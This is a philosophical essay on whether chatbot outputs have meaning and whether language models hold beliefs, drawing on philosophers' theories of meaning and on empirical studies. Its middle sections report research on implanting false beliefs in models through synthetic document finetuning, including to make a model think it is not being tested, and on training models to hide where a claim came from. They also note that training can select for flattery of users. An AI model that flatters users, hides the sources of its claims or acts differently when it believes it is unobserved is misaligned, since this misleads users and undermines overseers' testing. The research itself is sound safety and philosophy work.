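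## Can developers' intentions give the output meaning, or the model beliefs?

Like the shop's order numbers, many things mean something because somebody built a system that way. Samuel Wheeler's *Does ChatGPT refer with Names?* gives the example of a thermostat that displays "The temperature is 70.3 F". The thermostat doesn't intend anything, but its makers built it to show the room's temperature. So the display is true when the room is at 70.3 degrees, and false when the sensor has failed and the room is freezing.

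Perhaps Anthropic's developers give meaning to Claude's output "Madrid is the capital of Spain", just as the thermostat's makers give meaning to its display. By setting out to build something well informed, they might even have given Claude the belief that Madrid is the capital. These two suggestions need different kinds of evidence, because people can give a sign meaning by deciding to use it that way, but they can't make a thing believe something just by deciding that it does.

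### Form letters and weather reports

Stone and Stojnić call derived intentionality in machines relatively unproblematic, and they quote two philosophers who explained it in the early 1980s. John Searle wrote that our tools are "extensions of our purposes", so we naturally talk as if they had intentionality themselves. John Haugeland considered automatic systems that work on symbols by formal rules. On his account, the outputs of such a system have meaning if someone can find an interpretation on which they keep making sense, given the system's inputs and its other outputs. For example, a calculator displays 12 after someone presses 7, + and 5, and reading the display as a sum works for every other calculation too.

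Engineers have long built programs that turn data into text, such as the results of a weather simulation into a forecast, or the scoring record of a match into a news article. The engineers specify, step by step, which facts to report and how to put them into grammatical sentences. If a forecast contains the words "rain by noon", they can point to the numbers behind those words and to the rules that connect the two.

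The designers needn't have anyone in particular in mind. A bank's form letter addresses its recipient as "you", though the people who designed it have never met the bank's customers. Stone and Stojnić compare this to a billboard that reads "Jesus loves you", an example they take from Egan. Wheeler imagines sharing an email account with his son, who is also called Samuel, and receiving a "Message for SAMUEL" from Bank of America about shopping for a car. The message is for only one of them, although nobody at the bank was thinking of either.

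Wheeler explains this by collective intentionality, Searle's term for intentions that people share in a joint project, in this case the bank's dealings with its customers. More simply, the bank's staff intended each message for the person whose record the software was using, and that record belongs to one of the Samuels. The staff's general intention and the record together make the name refer to that Samuel.

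Stone and Stojnić report that Nickel (2013) and Green and Michel (2022) defend the further idea that such systems can speak for the people who design, develop and deploy them. That seems right in the bank's case. If Samuel receives a letter approving his loan, the bank has told him that he can have the money, even if no employee read the letter.

### Nobody wrote the sentence

Stone and Stojnić argue that chatbots are different because engineers design the chatbot but not the content of its sentences. A chatbot has weights that an algorithm adjusted. It generally has no data that it must put into words, and no grammar rules that match its sentences with what they convey. When ChatGPT invited Amanda Guinzburg to send over "those pieces", nobody at OpenAI had decided that the reply should mention her essays or chosen the words for doing so. Stone and Stojnić conclude that any explanation of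 what the words mean has to start from how the chatbot works.

The contrast is less sharp for chatbots that can look things up. A chatbot that fetches a timetable and outputs "The next train leaves at 9.14" does base its sentence on a record. But no engineer wrote a rule for turning that record into those words, so nobody can find out what the sentence means by examining the chatbot's design.

This makes it hard to say that a chatbot speaks for its developers. Stone and Stojnić mention research showing that chatbots give warmer feedback on work the user is invested in. A chatbot might therefore praise an essay to its author and criticise it to her rival. If the developers were speaking through the chatbot, they would have asserted both verdicts. It is more natural to say that they released a system that produces both.

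Wheeler agrees that nobody designed the individual sentences. He also rejects Koch's idea that the model's architecture links its names to the names in its training text. He thinks developers use that text only as data about which words follow which, much as someone might use philosophy books to count how often philosophers write "and". What the philosophers meant makes no difference to the count. But Wheeler's main evidence is ChatGPT's description of how it works, which, according to ChatGPT's output, came from published documents and not from introspection. He also thinks that the trained system has implicitly internalised a semantics and a conception of the world, which counting uses of "and" could not provide.

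Wheeler thinks the output gets its meaning from the designers' purpose. They set out to build a system that would answer people's questions with true sentences, and they succeeded. So the sentences are true or false in the way the thermostat's display is, except that nobody wrote a rule for each one.

However, the intention that outputs be true can't settle what they mean, because a sentence has to mean something before it can be true. Suppose a chatbot outputs "Barcelona is the capital of Spain". If the developers' wish for true sentences fixed its meaning, we could make it true by taking "Barcelona" to mean Madrid, and with similar reinterpretations the chatbot would never be wrong about anything. But the developers wanted sentences that are true when people read them as English, and this one isn't.

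With that addition, the developers' general intention works much like the bank's. They intend each output to mean whatever it means in the language of the conversation, and the conventions of English then determine the particular content, as the customer's record did for Samuel. Stone and Stojnić's objection doesn't defeat this proposal, since the developers don't have to foresee any sentence. The proposal also roughly meets Hattiangadi and Schoubye's requirement of an attitude that ties a string of characters to one community's conventions, although the attitude belongs to the developers.

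According to contextualists, the conventions of English leave open what Ana is ready for in "Ana is ready", and no developer had any intention about that. At most, the developers intended such sentences to mean what a reasonable user would take them to mean. In that case, the conversation determines whether the sentence means that Ana is ready for, say, an exam.

It is harder to show that the output needs the developers' intention to have meaning. A person on a beach could intend the marks left by the waves to be English, but that wouldn't turn them into a poem. The intention has to shape the output, and in a chatbot it does so only through training. We can therefore ask whether the output would still have meaning if the training were the same but the intention were missing.

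Coelho Mollo and Millière (2023), in *The Vector Grounding Problem*, point out that learning to predict text is mathematically equivalent to learning to compress it. Suppose a company trains a network on English text purely to compress files. An engineer types "The capital of Spain is" out of curiosity, and the network outputs "Madrid". Nobody built this network to state truths, but it learned from English text just as any other base model does. It would be strange if its "Madrid" named nothing until the company decided to sell a chatbot. Wheeler could reply that the engineer's curiosity gives the word a purpose, but then the purpose comes from a user, not from the design.

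The intention to build something *truthful* seems even less necessary. If a propagandist trained a chatbot to output falsehoods, people would correctly call its sentences false.

### What training selects

A system can have a function that nobody gave it. Millikan applied to words a kind of theory on which a thing's function is whatever explains why it persists, and Coelho Mollo and Millière apply the same kind of theory to a model's internal states. On this view, a state represents something if it carries information about it, as smoke carries information about fire, the system uses that information, and carrying it is the state's function. Without the last condition, a state could never misrepresent anything, whereas a frog's state for flies can misrepresent a speck of dirt as a fly.

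Coelho Mollo and Millière argue that training can give states inside a language model functions of this sort. In their example, human judges always choose the more truthful of two responses during posttraining. Suppose a state inside the model carries information about which city is the capital of which country. If this state helps to produce the chosen responses, training strengthens it for that reason, and carrying the information becomes its function. The model can still get capitals wrong, as the frog can take dirt for a fly.

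Grindrod found it odd that such a minor stage of training should make so much difference. They reply that he is confusing the question of what makes a model impressive with the question of what gives its internal states content. These need not have the same answer, since many simple animals have internal states with content.

Coelho Mollo and Millière argue more tentatively that pretraining can do the same. Their best evidence is Othello-GPT, a small network that researchers trained only to predict the next move in records of the board game Othello. Although the researchers gave it no information about the rules or the board, it developed patterns of activity that encode whether a square is empty or holds a disc belonging to the current player or the opponent. When researchers altered this activity so that a disc changed sides, the network's predictions changed to suit the new position. Coelho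 Mollo and Millière warn that ordinary text has nothing like Othello's fixed rules, and they expect pretraining to have this effect only in limited areas.

The researchers chose the records and the task, but nobody designed the patterns that encode the squares. Those patterns persisted because they helped the network predict legal moves. A state can apparently acquire a definite content in this way without anyone intending it.

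Training can also select for something developers don't intend. Developers want honest answers, but raters sometimes prefer flattering ones, and the algorithm optimizes for the ratings. Training may then strengthen a state that tracks what the user would like to hear, giving that state a function no developer wanted.

The same problem affects Coelho Mollo and Millière's example. Its judges prefer true responses, but real judges can only prefer responses they believe to be true. When the judges are right, a state that tracks the facts leads to the same ratings as one that tracks their opinions, but when they all share a mistake, training favours the state that tracks their opinions. So it may often be unclear which function a state has. Intentions don't help decide this, because the developers' preference for facts can affect the weights only through the ratings.

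Coelho Mollo and Millière have their own version of Wheeler's accidental duplicate, which separates intention from history more clearly. They imagine a network whose random starting weights happen to match those of a fully trained chatbot exactly. In their view, the network's states aren't about anything, because nothing selected them, although even brief training would begin to give them functions. They also consider a network that reaches a chatbot's exact weights by luck after pretraining alone, which would have only whatever content pretraining can provide.

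The developers of the lucky untrained network might also have intended to build a truthful chatbot. It would behave exactly as they hoped, but it would have learned nothing from anyone's writing. Wheeler holds that an accidental duplicate without human text in its past wouldn't provide truths, so presumably he would say the same here. If so, the developers' intention isn't enough even on his account, because the network must also have been trained on human text.

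### Setting out to make a model believe something

Coelho Mollo and Millière deliberately leave open whether language models have any mental states. A state that is about Madrid needn't be a belief, since a belief also has to guide inference and action. If a toymaker puts a recording of "I'm hungry" in a doll, the words mean that the doll is hungry because the toymaker chose them to mean that, but the doll still isn't hungry. Similarly, developers who want a model to believe something have to create a state in it that does what a belief does.

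Safety researchers have a practical reason to try to give a model beliefs. They might want it to believe that it isn't being tested, for example. In *Believe It or Not*, Slocum, Minder and colleagues (2025) tried to implant each of 24 false claims in Llama 3.3 70B, a model whose weights are public. Some claims were about events after the model's training data ended, such as Indonesia withdrawing its application to join the BRICS group in January 2025. Others contradicted recent news or technical knowledge. The hardest contradicted basic science, such as the claim that gravity follows an inverse cube law, so that doubling the distance between two bodies would divide the force by eight instead of four.

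The researchers compared three techniques:

- **Prompting.** Another model wrote 20 system prompts for each claim, as convincing as possible, and the researchers used the most effective one.
- **Direct editing.** An algorithm changed the weights to replace one association with another, such as a cake's usual baking temperature of 350°F with 450°F.
- **Synthetic document finetuning.** The researchers trained the model further on 40,000 generated documents, including news articles, textbooks and academic papers, all written as if the claim were true. They mixed in the same number of ordinary web pages.

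They then tested whether the model used the claim without being asked about it. For the claim about cakes, they had it write code for a smart oven, answer questions about safety rules in commercial bakeries, and estimate bakeries' equipment maintenance costs, which depend on how hot the ovens run.

Other tests put the model under pressure. In one, the researchers told the model that it had just been trained on something false and should answer from common sense. In another, a second model spent four turns pointing out contradictions.

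Direct editing did badly throughout. Models with a false claim in the prompt used it in related tasks but often abandoned it under pressure. Models trained on the documents also used the claim but usually stuck to it, sometimes defending it with details from the documents. Making a model reason for longer hardly changed the results. One model noted that 350°F was common advice but still settled on 450°F.

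Abandoning a claim under pressure doesn't show that a model never believed it, because people change their minds too. But when Slocum and colleagues told a model to *pretend* that a claim was true, it did well on direct questions and poorly once they also told it to scrutinise its own reasoning. The prompted models did much the same. The models trained on documents held up better, which suggests that they weren't just pretending.

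Evidence from inside the network was less clear. A classifier trained on ordinary true and false statements classified most of the implanted claims as true, whether they came from prompts or from documents. A stricter classifier could still pick out all but the most plausible ones. But Slocum and colleagues note that a model might represent a claim differently because of some quirk in the documents, not because it disbelieves the claim.

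The researchers wanted the model to believe all 24 claims, but whether it did, by these tests, depended on the technique and the claim. How likely the original model had considered a claim accounted for about 60 per cent of the variation in success on most measures (r² near 0.6). Variety in the documents also mattered. The model endorsed one of the most implausible claims 80 per cent of the time when trained on 40,000 different documents, but only 50 per cent of the time after the same amount of training on 2,000. It made no difference whether the documents cited famous people and institutions, invented ones or none.

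Someone who gives developers' intentions a role in belief will also require the training to have worked. Training that only partly works is more of a problem for this view. The model trained on the false inverse cube law of gravity used the law to solve physics problems, but identified it as false when researchers asked it to find the errors in a text containing it. The developers' intention was clear, and the training had some effect. But we can't tell from the intention whether the model believed the law, and neither answer fits everything it did.

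Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, reports that Anthropic's efforts to shape Claude's character often change its behaviour only in narrow contexts. Character isn't the same as belief, but this is another case in which developers aim for a general disposition and get one that appears only in some situations.

### False beliefs that nobody wanted

Developers who want a chatbot to give true answers still get false ones. Stone and Stojnić mention invented references that ended up in court cases and government reports. Not every false answer indicates a false belief. When ChatGPT quoted lines that Guinzburg never wrote, it may not have had any lasting state about her essay, and it soon output a different account. A misconception common on the web is a better candidate for a false belief. A model might repeat it, rely on it when writing code and defend it when challenged.

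If the 40,000 documents about cakes had come from a parody website, and developers had trained a model on them without noticing, that model would have the same weights as the one in the experiment, all else being equal. It would also set the smart oven to 450°F and argue for that temperature in a debate. If the researchers' model believes that cakes bake at 450°F, then so does this one. This is a fairer comparison than an accidental duplicate, because the two models have the same training history and only their developers' intentions differ. It suggests that a model can have a belief that no developer intended it to have.

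Developers' intentions might still matter indirectly. On Hofweber and colleagues' account, a state is a belief only if it is subject to a standard of truth, and the developers might impose that standard. But the researchers in the experiment wanted the model to be wrong about cakes. The resulting state does what they wanted but is defective as a belief, so the standard it fails to meet can't come from what they wanted. That standard may come from the model's earlier posttraining, if raters rewarded accurate answers then, which would make it another product of what the training rewarded.

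Appealing to function also raises a difficulty here. The finetuning strengthened the new state because it helped the model predict false documents, not because it carried information about ovens. Coelho Mollo and Millière can reply by distinguishing basic representations from complex ones that get some of their content from the basic ones. The model's states for cakes and temperatures may keep the functions they acquired in earlier training, and the finetuning may have combined them in a way that misrepresents how people bake. This reply seems reasonable, though the experiments didn't test it.

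Developers' intentions can also affect how good the evidence for a belief is. Sutradhar and Roger (2026), in *Can you make models believe false facts in the prompt?*, wanted a single model that would believe any claim placed in a special slot in its prompt. They trained small models on documents about thousands of false claims, with each document's claim in the slot. Then they tested the models on new claims and counted how often a model acted on the claim without mentioning the prompt as its source. On simple questions, the rate for their main model rose from 0.09 before training to 0.65 after training on 100 claims, and to 0.86 after 10,000. Under pressure, this model abandoned claims more readily than models that were each trained on a single claim.

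Sutradhar and Roger define believing a claim as behaving as if one does. In a further experiment, they rewarded the model for acting on the claim and never mentioning where it came from. On some tests, the model then did as well as models trained on a single claim. But they warn that these scores are harder to trust, because the tests measured almost the same behavior that the training rewarded. A model that only learned to hide where it got a claim could score as well as one that believed it.

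## What do users' intentions contribute?

Users put claims into prompts too, usually to get an answer. Suppose Sita babysits Malik, who is five years old and 130 cm tall. She gives a chatbot his age and height and asks whether this is unusual, and the chatbot outputs "He is quite tall." She takes this to mean that he is tall for a five-year-old. She pastes the sentence into a message to his parents and later tells a friend, "The chatbot thinks Malik is tall."

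Sita prompted the sentence, read it, adopted it as her own statement and reported it as a belief. Her intentions can help determine what the chatbot's text means, and they do much to determine what her message and her report mean. But they can give the chatbot a belief about Malik only by affecting what she types.

### The user who asks

As Hattiangadi and Schoubye allow, a user's question can supply the comparison that "tall" needs. It is less clear whether Sita's intention supplies it here or only her words do. Perhaps she wanted to know how Malik compares with the other children at his basketball club, who are all very tall, but didn't mention the club. The reply still compares him with other five-year-olds, because she typed his age, so it isn't a false statement about the club.

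Intention matters more when the reply takes a word's reference from the question. Suppose a user thinking of the town of Madrid in Iowa types "Is Madrid a nice place to live?" and the chatbot outputs only "Yes, it is." The word "it" seems to refer to whatever the user's "Madrid" referred to. If a speaker's intention decides between places that share a name, the reply is about the town in Iowa. But the state that produced the reply may carry information about the Spanish capital, so that a longer reply would have mentioned the Prado. The user's intention would then have given the reply a content that doesn't match anything in the model.

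A user's intention can't affect what the model believes unless it changes the prompt. Suppose two people type Sita's message word for word. One is sincere, and the other is testing the chatbot, knowing that Malik is actually seven. With the same settings and random draws, the model goes through the same computation both times, so if it comes to believe in one conversation that Malik is five, it also does in the other.

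Often, though, people's words do reveal what they want, and there is evidence that models represent this. Kwon (2026), in *They Infer What You Meant*, constructed 120 messages in which someone shares a thing they have made, such as a birdhouse. In half of them the sender wants admiration, and in the other half criticism. Both versions end with the same words ("Okay, here it is: the birdhouse. It works now.") and differ only in the sentence before them. In one version the sender is proud of the birdhouse and doesn't usually share things, and in the other the sender would rather hear about its flaws now than later.

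Kwon trained a probe to distinguish the two kinds of message using the network's internal activity just before it replied. To stop the probe from relying on particular words, Kwon used eight wordings for each intent, trained the probe on seven and tested it on the eighth. A classifier that saw only which words a message contained did no better than chance. In all six models Kwon tested, the probe made essentially no mistakes at its best point in the network.

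In a harder version, the senders didn't state what they wanted but mentioned only, for example, that the object was a birthday present for their mother or that it was going into a portfolio. The probe still classified 87 to 95 per cent of the messages correctly, though the word-based classifier also got 65 per cent right here.

The replies didn't always fit the sender's intent. When the sender wanted admiration, three of the six models gave no feedback only 57 to 65 per cent of the time, while the other three gave none 82 to 93 per cent of the time. For one of the weaker models, an explicit instruction about the sender's intent raised the figure from 65 to 93 per cent, but a vague instruction to consider what the person was looking for lowered it to 45 per cent.

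Kwon also raised the figure to 98 per cent without any instruction, by adding a vector to the model's internal activity. This is some evidence that the model already had the information and wasn't using it. But in two of the models, such a vector also suppressed most of the criticism that other senders had asked for. And when Kwon tried a different contrast, between wanting sympathy and wanting help, the probe was right 71 to 86 per cent of the time and random vectors changed the replies about as much as the learned one. The six models were also small, with roughly 3 to 14 billion weights, and nearly all the messages followed templates, the exceptions being 23 that Kwon wrote.

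Nobody in this experiment had built a birdhouse, so the probe detected an intention that the words conveyed but no sender had. A prompt can apparently convey what a user wants publicly, just as Sita's question supplies the comparison with five-year-olds. It is harder to say whether the models *believed* that a sender wanted admiration. Beliefs guide action, and three of the models often offered tips anyway. This isn't conclusive, since people who know a friend wants praise sometimes give advice too.

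### The user who reads

Sita shows the reply to Tom, who hasn't seen her question and doesn't know how old Malik is. He takes "He is quite tall" to mean that Malik is tall for a person in general. If a reader's interpretation were enough to give the chatbot a belief with that content, the chatbot would believe that Malik is tall for a five-year-old because of Sita, and that he is tall for a person because of Tom. It would have acquired the second belief when Tom read the reply, perhaps days after the conversation ended. If Sita had closed the window without reading the reply, the chatbot would have had neither belief.

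A belief is supposed to guide what its owner does next. That counts against avoiding these results by making belief relative to a reader, so that the chatbot believes one thing for Sita and another for Tom. If Sita asks which pyjamas to buy and the chatbot recommends a pair made for eight-year-olds, the belief that Malik is tall for his age would help explain the recommendation. Tom's interpretation wouldn't, and the chatbot would have made the same recommendation if Tom had never seen the screen. Even on Daniel Dennett's view, which ties having beliefs to how well they explain behaviour, an interpretation doesn't count just because somebody holds it.

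If the reply is ordinary English, Tom has misunderstood it. Hattiangadi and Schoubye can't quite say this, because they think a chatbot's output has no intention behind it to misunderstand. In their view, an interpretation of the output can be unhelpful but can't strictly be a misunderstanding. Yet if Tom scrolled up and read the question, he would probably say "Oh, I see, for a five-year-old." He would be correcting a mistake about what the sentence meant, not just choosing a more useful way to read it.

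### Learning by make-believe

Mallory gives readers a larger role. He holds that chatbots' outputs have meaning only within a game of make-believe, and he relies on Kendall Walton's theory of fiction, in which a prop is an object whose real features help determine what people should imagine. Baker Street is a prop in the Sherlock Holmes stories. Because the real street is near Regent's Park, readers should imagine that Holmes lives near the park, even if Conan Doyle never wrote this. For Mallory, a chatbot's output is likewise a prop for imagining a character who answers questions.

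People usually care more about the story than the prop, but they can also use a prop to find something out. Mallory's example is a pocket calculator, which doesn't know what numerals are and displays a particular answer that nobody intended. We still treat the "2" on its screen as the numeral we would write ourselves, and we speak of asking it a question. Mallory regards this too as make-believe, whose rules depend partly on the user's purpose. Someone checking which words a calculator can spell upside down will read the same marks differently.

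We learn from a calculator because its display reliably matches the results of arithmetic. People can play a similar game with a Ouija board, but they don't learn anything about the world from it, because its messages aren't reliably connected to the facts. So the user's intentions may determine which game she is playing, but whether she can learn from the device depends on how it works.

The main objection is that, on this account, a chatbot is no more a speaker than a calculator is. Mallory accepts this. He compares progress in chatbots with progress in computer games, where today's characters have expressive faces, unlike Pac-Man, but are just as fictional. Williams and Bayne (2024), in *Chatting with Bots*, find this unsatisfying because chatbots can often defend what they have output, explain the reasons for it and retract it when someone shows that it is unsupported. They think these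 abilities make chatbots more like human speakers in substance as well as in appearance.

Mallory can reply that his theory concerns what the text means, not what is inside the machine, and that it covers only the chatbots that existed when he wrote, in 2023. The reply is fair, but it leaves open whether chatbots have beliefs. A child can pretend that a statue is alive when the supposed statue is actually a street performer standing still. Users who pretend that a chatbot believes something could likewise be right.

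*Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* (2025) considers a simpler explanation of how people learn from chatbots. On this view, a sentence can pass on knowledge as long as some state that carries the information reliably causes the sentence, even if that state is not a belief and nothing intended to speak. An airport announcement is just as useful when a computer makes it as when an employee does. If this is right, Sita can learn from the reply without pretending anything, and her learning from it is no evidence that the chatbot believed it.

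### The user who adopts

When Sita pastes "He is quite tall" into her message, it becomes her statement. Malik's parents can blame her if it is wrong. Her intentions also determine what it means, in whatever way a speaker's intentions normally do. If she had put the same sentence into a message about Malik's father, "he" would have referred to the father, even though the chatbot's output wasn't about him.

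Mallory quotes a case of Herman Cappelen's in which someone finds writing on the ground and uses it to ask people for a quarter. The writing turns out to be an accidental ink spill, but Cappelen thinks it would be preposterous to conclude that the person never asked for a quarter. That seems right, but the person made the request, and the spill wasn't a request before anyone picked it up. In the same way, Sita's message can express her belief about Malik without changing what the chatbot's sentence meant earlier or what the chatbot believed.

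A user can also adopt text in advance, for instance by letting an AI assistant answer her email. Williams and Bayne discuss Nickel's example of a father who sends his eight-year-old daughter to buy flour. The request she makes is her father's. They point out that in an ordinary conversation, a chatbot has no obvious person on whose behalf it speaks. But an assistant that a user has authorised to write for her does speak on her behalf, so if it writes "Thursday suits me", she may be committed to Thursday even though she hasn't read the message.

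Williams and Bayne draw on work by Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn to argue that there are two different ways of speaking for someone. A person who reads out someone else's script only passes on what the other person says. A lawyer who is free to choose what to say for a client makes claims about what the client thinks, and needs beliefs of her own to do so. The user's permission may make the user responsible for what the assistant writes in either case, but if the assistant needs beliefs to speak as the lawyer does, that permission can't provide them.

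### The user who reports

Sita's intentions matter most when she says "The chatbot thinks Malik is tall", because what someone claims with a belief report can depend on context even when the words stay the same. In *The Prince and the Phone Booth*, Crimmins and Perry (1989) illustrate this with *The Prince and the Pauper*, in which Prince Edward Tudor changes places with a poor boy. The nobleman Miles Hendon meets Edward dressed in rags and doesn't bow. Someone describing the scene can truly say of the boy, "Miles did not believe that he was of royal blood." The same person can also truly say, "Miles believed that Edward Tudor was of royal blood", although the boy is Edward Tudor.

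Crimmins and Perry treat a belief as a particular thing in someone's head that contains *notions*, which are rather like mental files on people and objects. Miles has had one notion of the prince for years. He acquires another when he sees an angry mob attack a boy in rags, and he doesn't realise that both are notions of the same person. A belief report is usually about a certain notion without mentioning it, much as "It's raining" is about a certain place without mentioning it. In a simplified version with only one notion, *n*, a report that *a* believes that *p* is true at time *t* if and only if:

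∃*b* (*b* is a belief that *a* has at *t*, *b* has the content *p*, and *b* involves *n*)

The reporter's intentions help determine which notion *n* is, along with the wording and the rest of the conversation. The same report can therefore be true in one conversation and false in another. In Saul Kripke's example, Pierre hears in France about a pretty city called Londres. He later moves to London, finds it ugly and never realises it is the same city. "Pierre believes that London is pretty" is true in a discussion of the stories he heard and false in a discussion of his new home.

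The reporter doesn't supply *b*, however. Crimmins and Perry imagine someone who sees a blind man facing a distant building and, not knowing he is blind, says, "He believes that that building is far away." The speaker is trying to talk about the notion the man has from seeing the building, but there isn't one, so anyone who replies "He doesn't believe that" is right.

Sita could make the same sort of mistake. Perhaps she had earlier uploaded a photograph of children, including Malik, at a swimming pool, but didn't name him. Her intentions can determine that her report is about the boy whose height she typed in, not the boy in the photograph. But her intentions can't make the report true if the model has no beliefs about either boy.

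Some philosophers deny that a report can be about something that no part of the sentence stands for. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Propositional Attitude Reports* describes one worry, that this would let a sentence say almost anything. In the right setting, someone might use "2 + 2 = 4" to communicate that they are going to the shop, but the sentence doesn't say so. Such a critic might hold that "Miles believed that he was of royal blood" is true but misleading, because Miles does have *some* belief with that content. This resembles the minimalist's treatment of "Ana is ready". This dispute doesn't affect whether Sita's intentions could create a belief, since on both theories a report is true only if the believer already has one.

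Sita may not have been attributing a belief. Mallory discusses the remark "Siri says that the film is on at 8pm", which he considers literally false because Siri, Apple's voice assistant, doesn't say anything. A listener who wants to know when the film starts can ignore the false assumption and still learn the time. Sita's friend can likewise ignore the assumption that the chatbot thinks, and learn that Malik is tall for his age, or just that the chatbot produced output to that effect. What Sita meant to convey may be true even if the chatbot has no beliefs.

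### What people say about machines

Loose talk of this kind makes it hard to know what people are committed to when they say that a chatbot believes something. *Are Attributions of Consciousness to AI Chatbots Epistemically Innocent?* (Peters, 2026) makes a similar point about claims that chatbots are conscious, where the same words can express a pretence, a belief or a delusion.

Before chatbots were popular, Kneer (2021), in *Can a Robot Lie?*, asked 333 people in the United States about a hotel receptionist called Ken. Some read that Ken was an experienced employee, and others that he was an advanced robot. A guest asks to see the manager. Ken thinks she is in her office and doesn't want anyone to disturb her, so he says she isn't in the hotel. In one version she is there, but in another she has gone out without Ken's knowledge, so what he says happens to be true.

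When Ken's statement was false, 92 per cent of participants said he had lied, whether he was a human or a robot. When it was accidentally true, 75 per cent said the human had lied and 64 per cent said the robot had, a difference that could easily be due to chance. In every version, roughly three-quarters or more thought Ken had intended to deceive the guest. Participants blamed the robot about as much as the human.

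But the story stated that Ken "knows" the manager's routine and "thinks" that she is in her office, so participants who accepted the story had already accepted that the robot had beliefs. Their answers suggest that people don't reserve the word "lie" for humans, but not that they would have attributed beliefs to the robot without being told it had them. Kneer also mentions a study in which people were willing to call an AI system's painting art but not to say that the system believed it was making a painting.

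How someone describes a language model can affect which mental capacities people think it has. *Presenting Large Language Models as Companions Affects What Mental Capacities People Attribute* (2025) reports an experiment in which some participants watched a video that presented language models as machines, as tools or as companions, and others watched no video. All participants then rated how far language models have each of 40 mental capacities, including having intentions, remembering things and feeling tired. Presenting the models as companions affected the ratings. Because the models themselves stayed the same, the change in ratings isn't evidence of what the models can do, unless the video taught people something true about how they work.

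Kneer argues that people judge and interact with robots according to their ordinary ideas about minds, not philosophers' stricter theories. That is a good reason to use surveys to find out whom people will trust or blame. Surveys can also provide evidence about what "believe" and "lie" ordinarily mean, which makes it harder to dismiss talk of lying robots as a misuse of English. But they can't establish that a particular chatbot has the states those words describe.

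Surveys could better separate belief from pretence by asking people what they think follows from their claims about a chatbot. Mallory observes that if Weizenbaum's secretary had really taken the chatbot ELIZA for an intelligent being, she might have worried about switching it off at night. If people say that a chatbot believes Malik is tall, researchers could ask them what size of coat it would recommend for him and whether it would still believe he is tall in a new conversation. Someone speaking loosely might have no opinion about the new conversation, but someone who meant it would be making a prediction that researchers could compare with what the chatbot does.

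## Does producing a meaningful sentence show that the model believes it?

People's descriptions of a chatbot can't show that it has beliefs, so the evidence has to come from the chatbot. Producing a meaningful sentence, such as "Madrid is the capital of Spain", isn't enough to show belief. The sentence has its ordinary meaning when it is printed in an atlas, played from a recording of someone reading the atlas aloud, or spoken by an actor in a play. But the atlas and the recording don't believe anything. The actor probably does believe that Madrid is the capital, but her saying so on stage is no evidence that she does, because she would have said "Barcelona is the capital of Spain" if the script had called for it.

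### Uttering, saying and asserting

The philosopher J. L. Austin distinguished several acts people perform by speaking. Green explains them with the Swahili sentence "Mbwa anabweka", which means that the dog barks. Someone who knows a little Swahili grammar, but not these words, can utter them as a sentence with a noun and a verb. Austin called this a phatic act. Someone who also understands the sentence says *that* the dog barks, which is a locutionary act. An actor can do this on stage without claiming that the dog barks. Making that claim is an illocutionary act, because the speaker commits herself to its truth.

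Green argues that language models perform at least phatic acts, because their output depends on grammar, and there is strong evidence that they acquire a sophisticated command of it. By contrast, dust that happens to settle in the shape of "Mbwa anabweka" contains no words, because Swahili grammar had no effect on where it fell. Words uttered in a phatic act keep their usual meaning, which is why a person can say something true in Swahili without knowing what they have said. Green concludes that a model's words also keep their usual meaning. Unlike Koch's argument from chains of reference, this argument covers words like "every" and "not" as well as names.

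Sensitivity to grammar can't be the whole explanation, though. English\*, the language that Hattiangadi and Schoubye imagined, has the grammar of English but different meanings, so a system's command of that grammar doesn't determine which language it is using. Green's argument also needs the model to have learned from English text. With that addition, the argument is convincing and requires very little of the model. Green takes no position on whether models understand their sentences or assert anything with them. The person who utters the Swahili sentence without understanding it needn't have any belief about a dog.

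### What assertion and sincerity add

In 1942 G. E. Moore noticed that it is absurd to say "It is raining, but I don't believe that it is," even though the sentence could be true, since it often rains without my knowing. Moore's explanation was that anyone who asserts something implies that they believe or know it, so the speaker implies that she believes it is raining and then denies believing it. The absurdity disappears if she is only reading the words aloud.

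Zheng, Cao and colleagues (2026), in *Assertion and Belief*, tested whether 12 language models recognise this. They told the models that someone called Robin had sincerely made a statement, and asked whether what Robin said made sense. Overall, the models accepted sentences like Moore's less often than ordinary sentences but more often than outright contradictions, as people do. The researchers then had Robin read "The side gate is closed" from a worksheet and add her own comment, "but I don't believe that." Acceptance rose by 53 percentage points on average when the models reasoned before answering, and by 40 when they didn't. Acceptance of an ordinary sentence rose by only 6 and 15 points, respectively.

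So the models' answers reflect the difference between asserting and reading aloud, but this doesn't seem to come from thinking about Robin's state of mind. Zheng and colleagues asked the models which sentences Robin could say in various situations, and separately which situations she could be in if she said a given sentence. In one situation, Robin's evidence shows that something is true but she believes it is false. The models answered that she would deny it, yet they also took a sentence like Moore's to come from someone in that situation. Some models' written reasoning mentioned Moore by name in more than 89 per cent of cases. Zheng and colleagues conclude that the models seem to have learned which sentences are odd without learning what assertion demands of the speaker. The questions were also all about Robin, so a model could answer them perfectly without asserting anything in its own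 voice.

Philosophers disagree about what it would take for a chatbot to assert something. *Cooperative Speech, Semantic Competence, and AI* quotes Bernard Williams, who held in 1973 that the concept of assertion involves deciding to say something that may or may not match one's beliefs. If that is right, we have to know that a chatbot can have beliefs before we can call its output an assertion. Patrick Butlin and Emanuel Viebahn, in *AI assertion* (2025), require that the system's outputs have the function of describing things and that others be able to sanction it. They think models that have only been pretrained fail the first requirement. Someone could check both requirements without knowing whether the system has beliefs, so meeting them wouldn't show that it has any.

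A model's failure to assert wouldn't show that it has no beliefs, either. Tiehen, in *LLMs Lack a Theory of Mind and So Can't Perform Speech Acts*, argues that models can't understand causal relations, so they can't understand other minds, and so they can't perform speech acts such as assertion. Even if Tiehen is right, models might still have beliefs, as dogs apparently do.

Assertion doesn't guarantee belief in people either, because people lie. A liar represents herself as believing what she asserts when she doesn't. By definition, a sincere speaker believes what she asserts, so showing that an assertion is sincere requires showing that the speaker believes it.

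Some honest assertions may also lack a matching belief. Zheng and colleagues describe someone who has good evidence that a glass skywalk is safe, from inspections and many safe crossings, but who steps back because she expects the glass to give way. On an account they take from Jennifer Lackey, she may properly assert that the skywalk is safe because her evidence makes that reasonable to believe, even though she doesn't believe it. A chatbot that summarises a web page it has just retrieved might similarly have good grounds for its output without believing it.

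### A proposition too thin to act on

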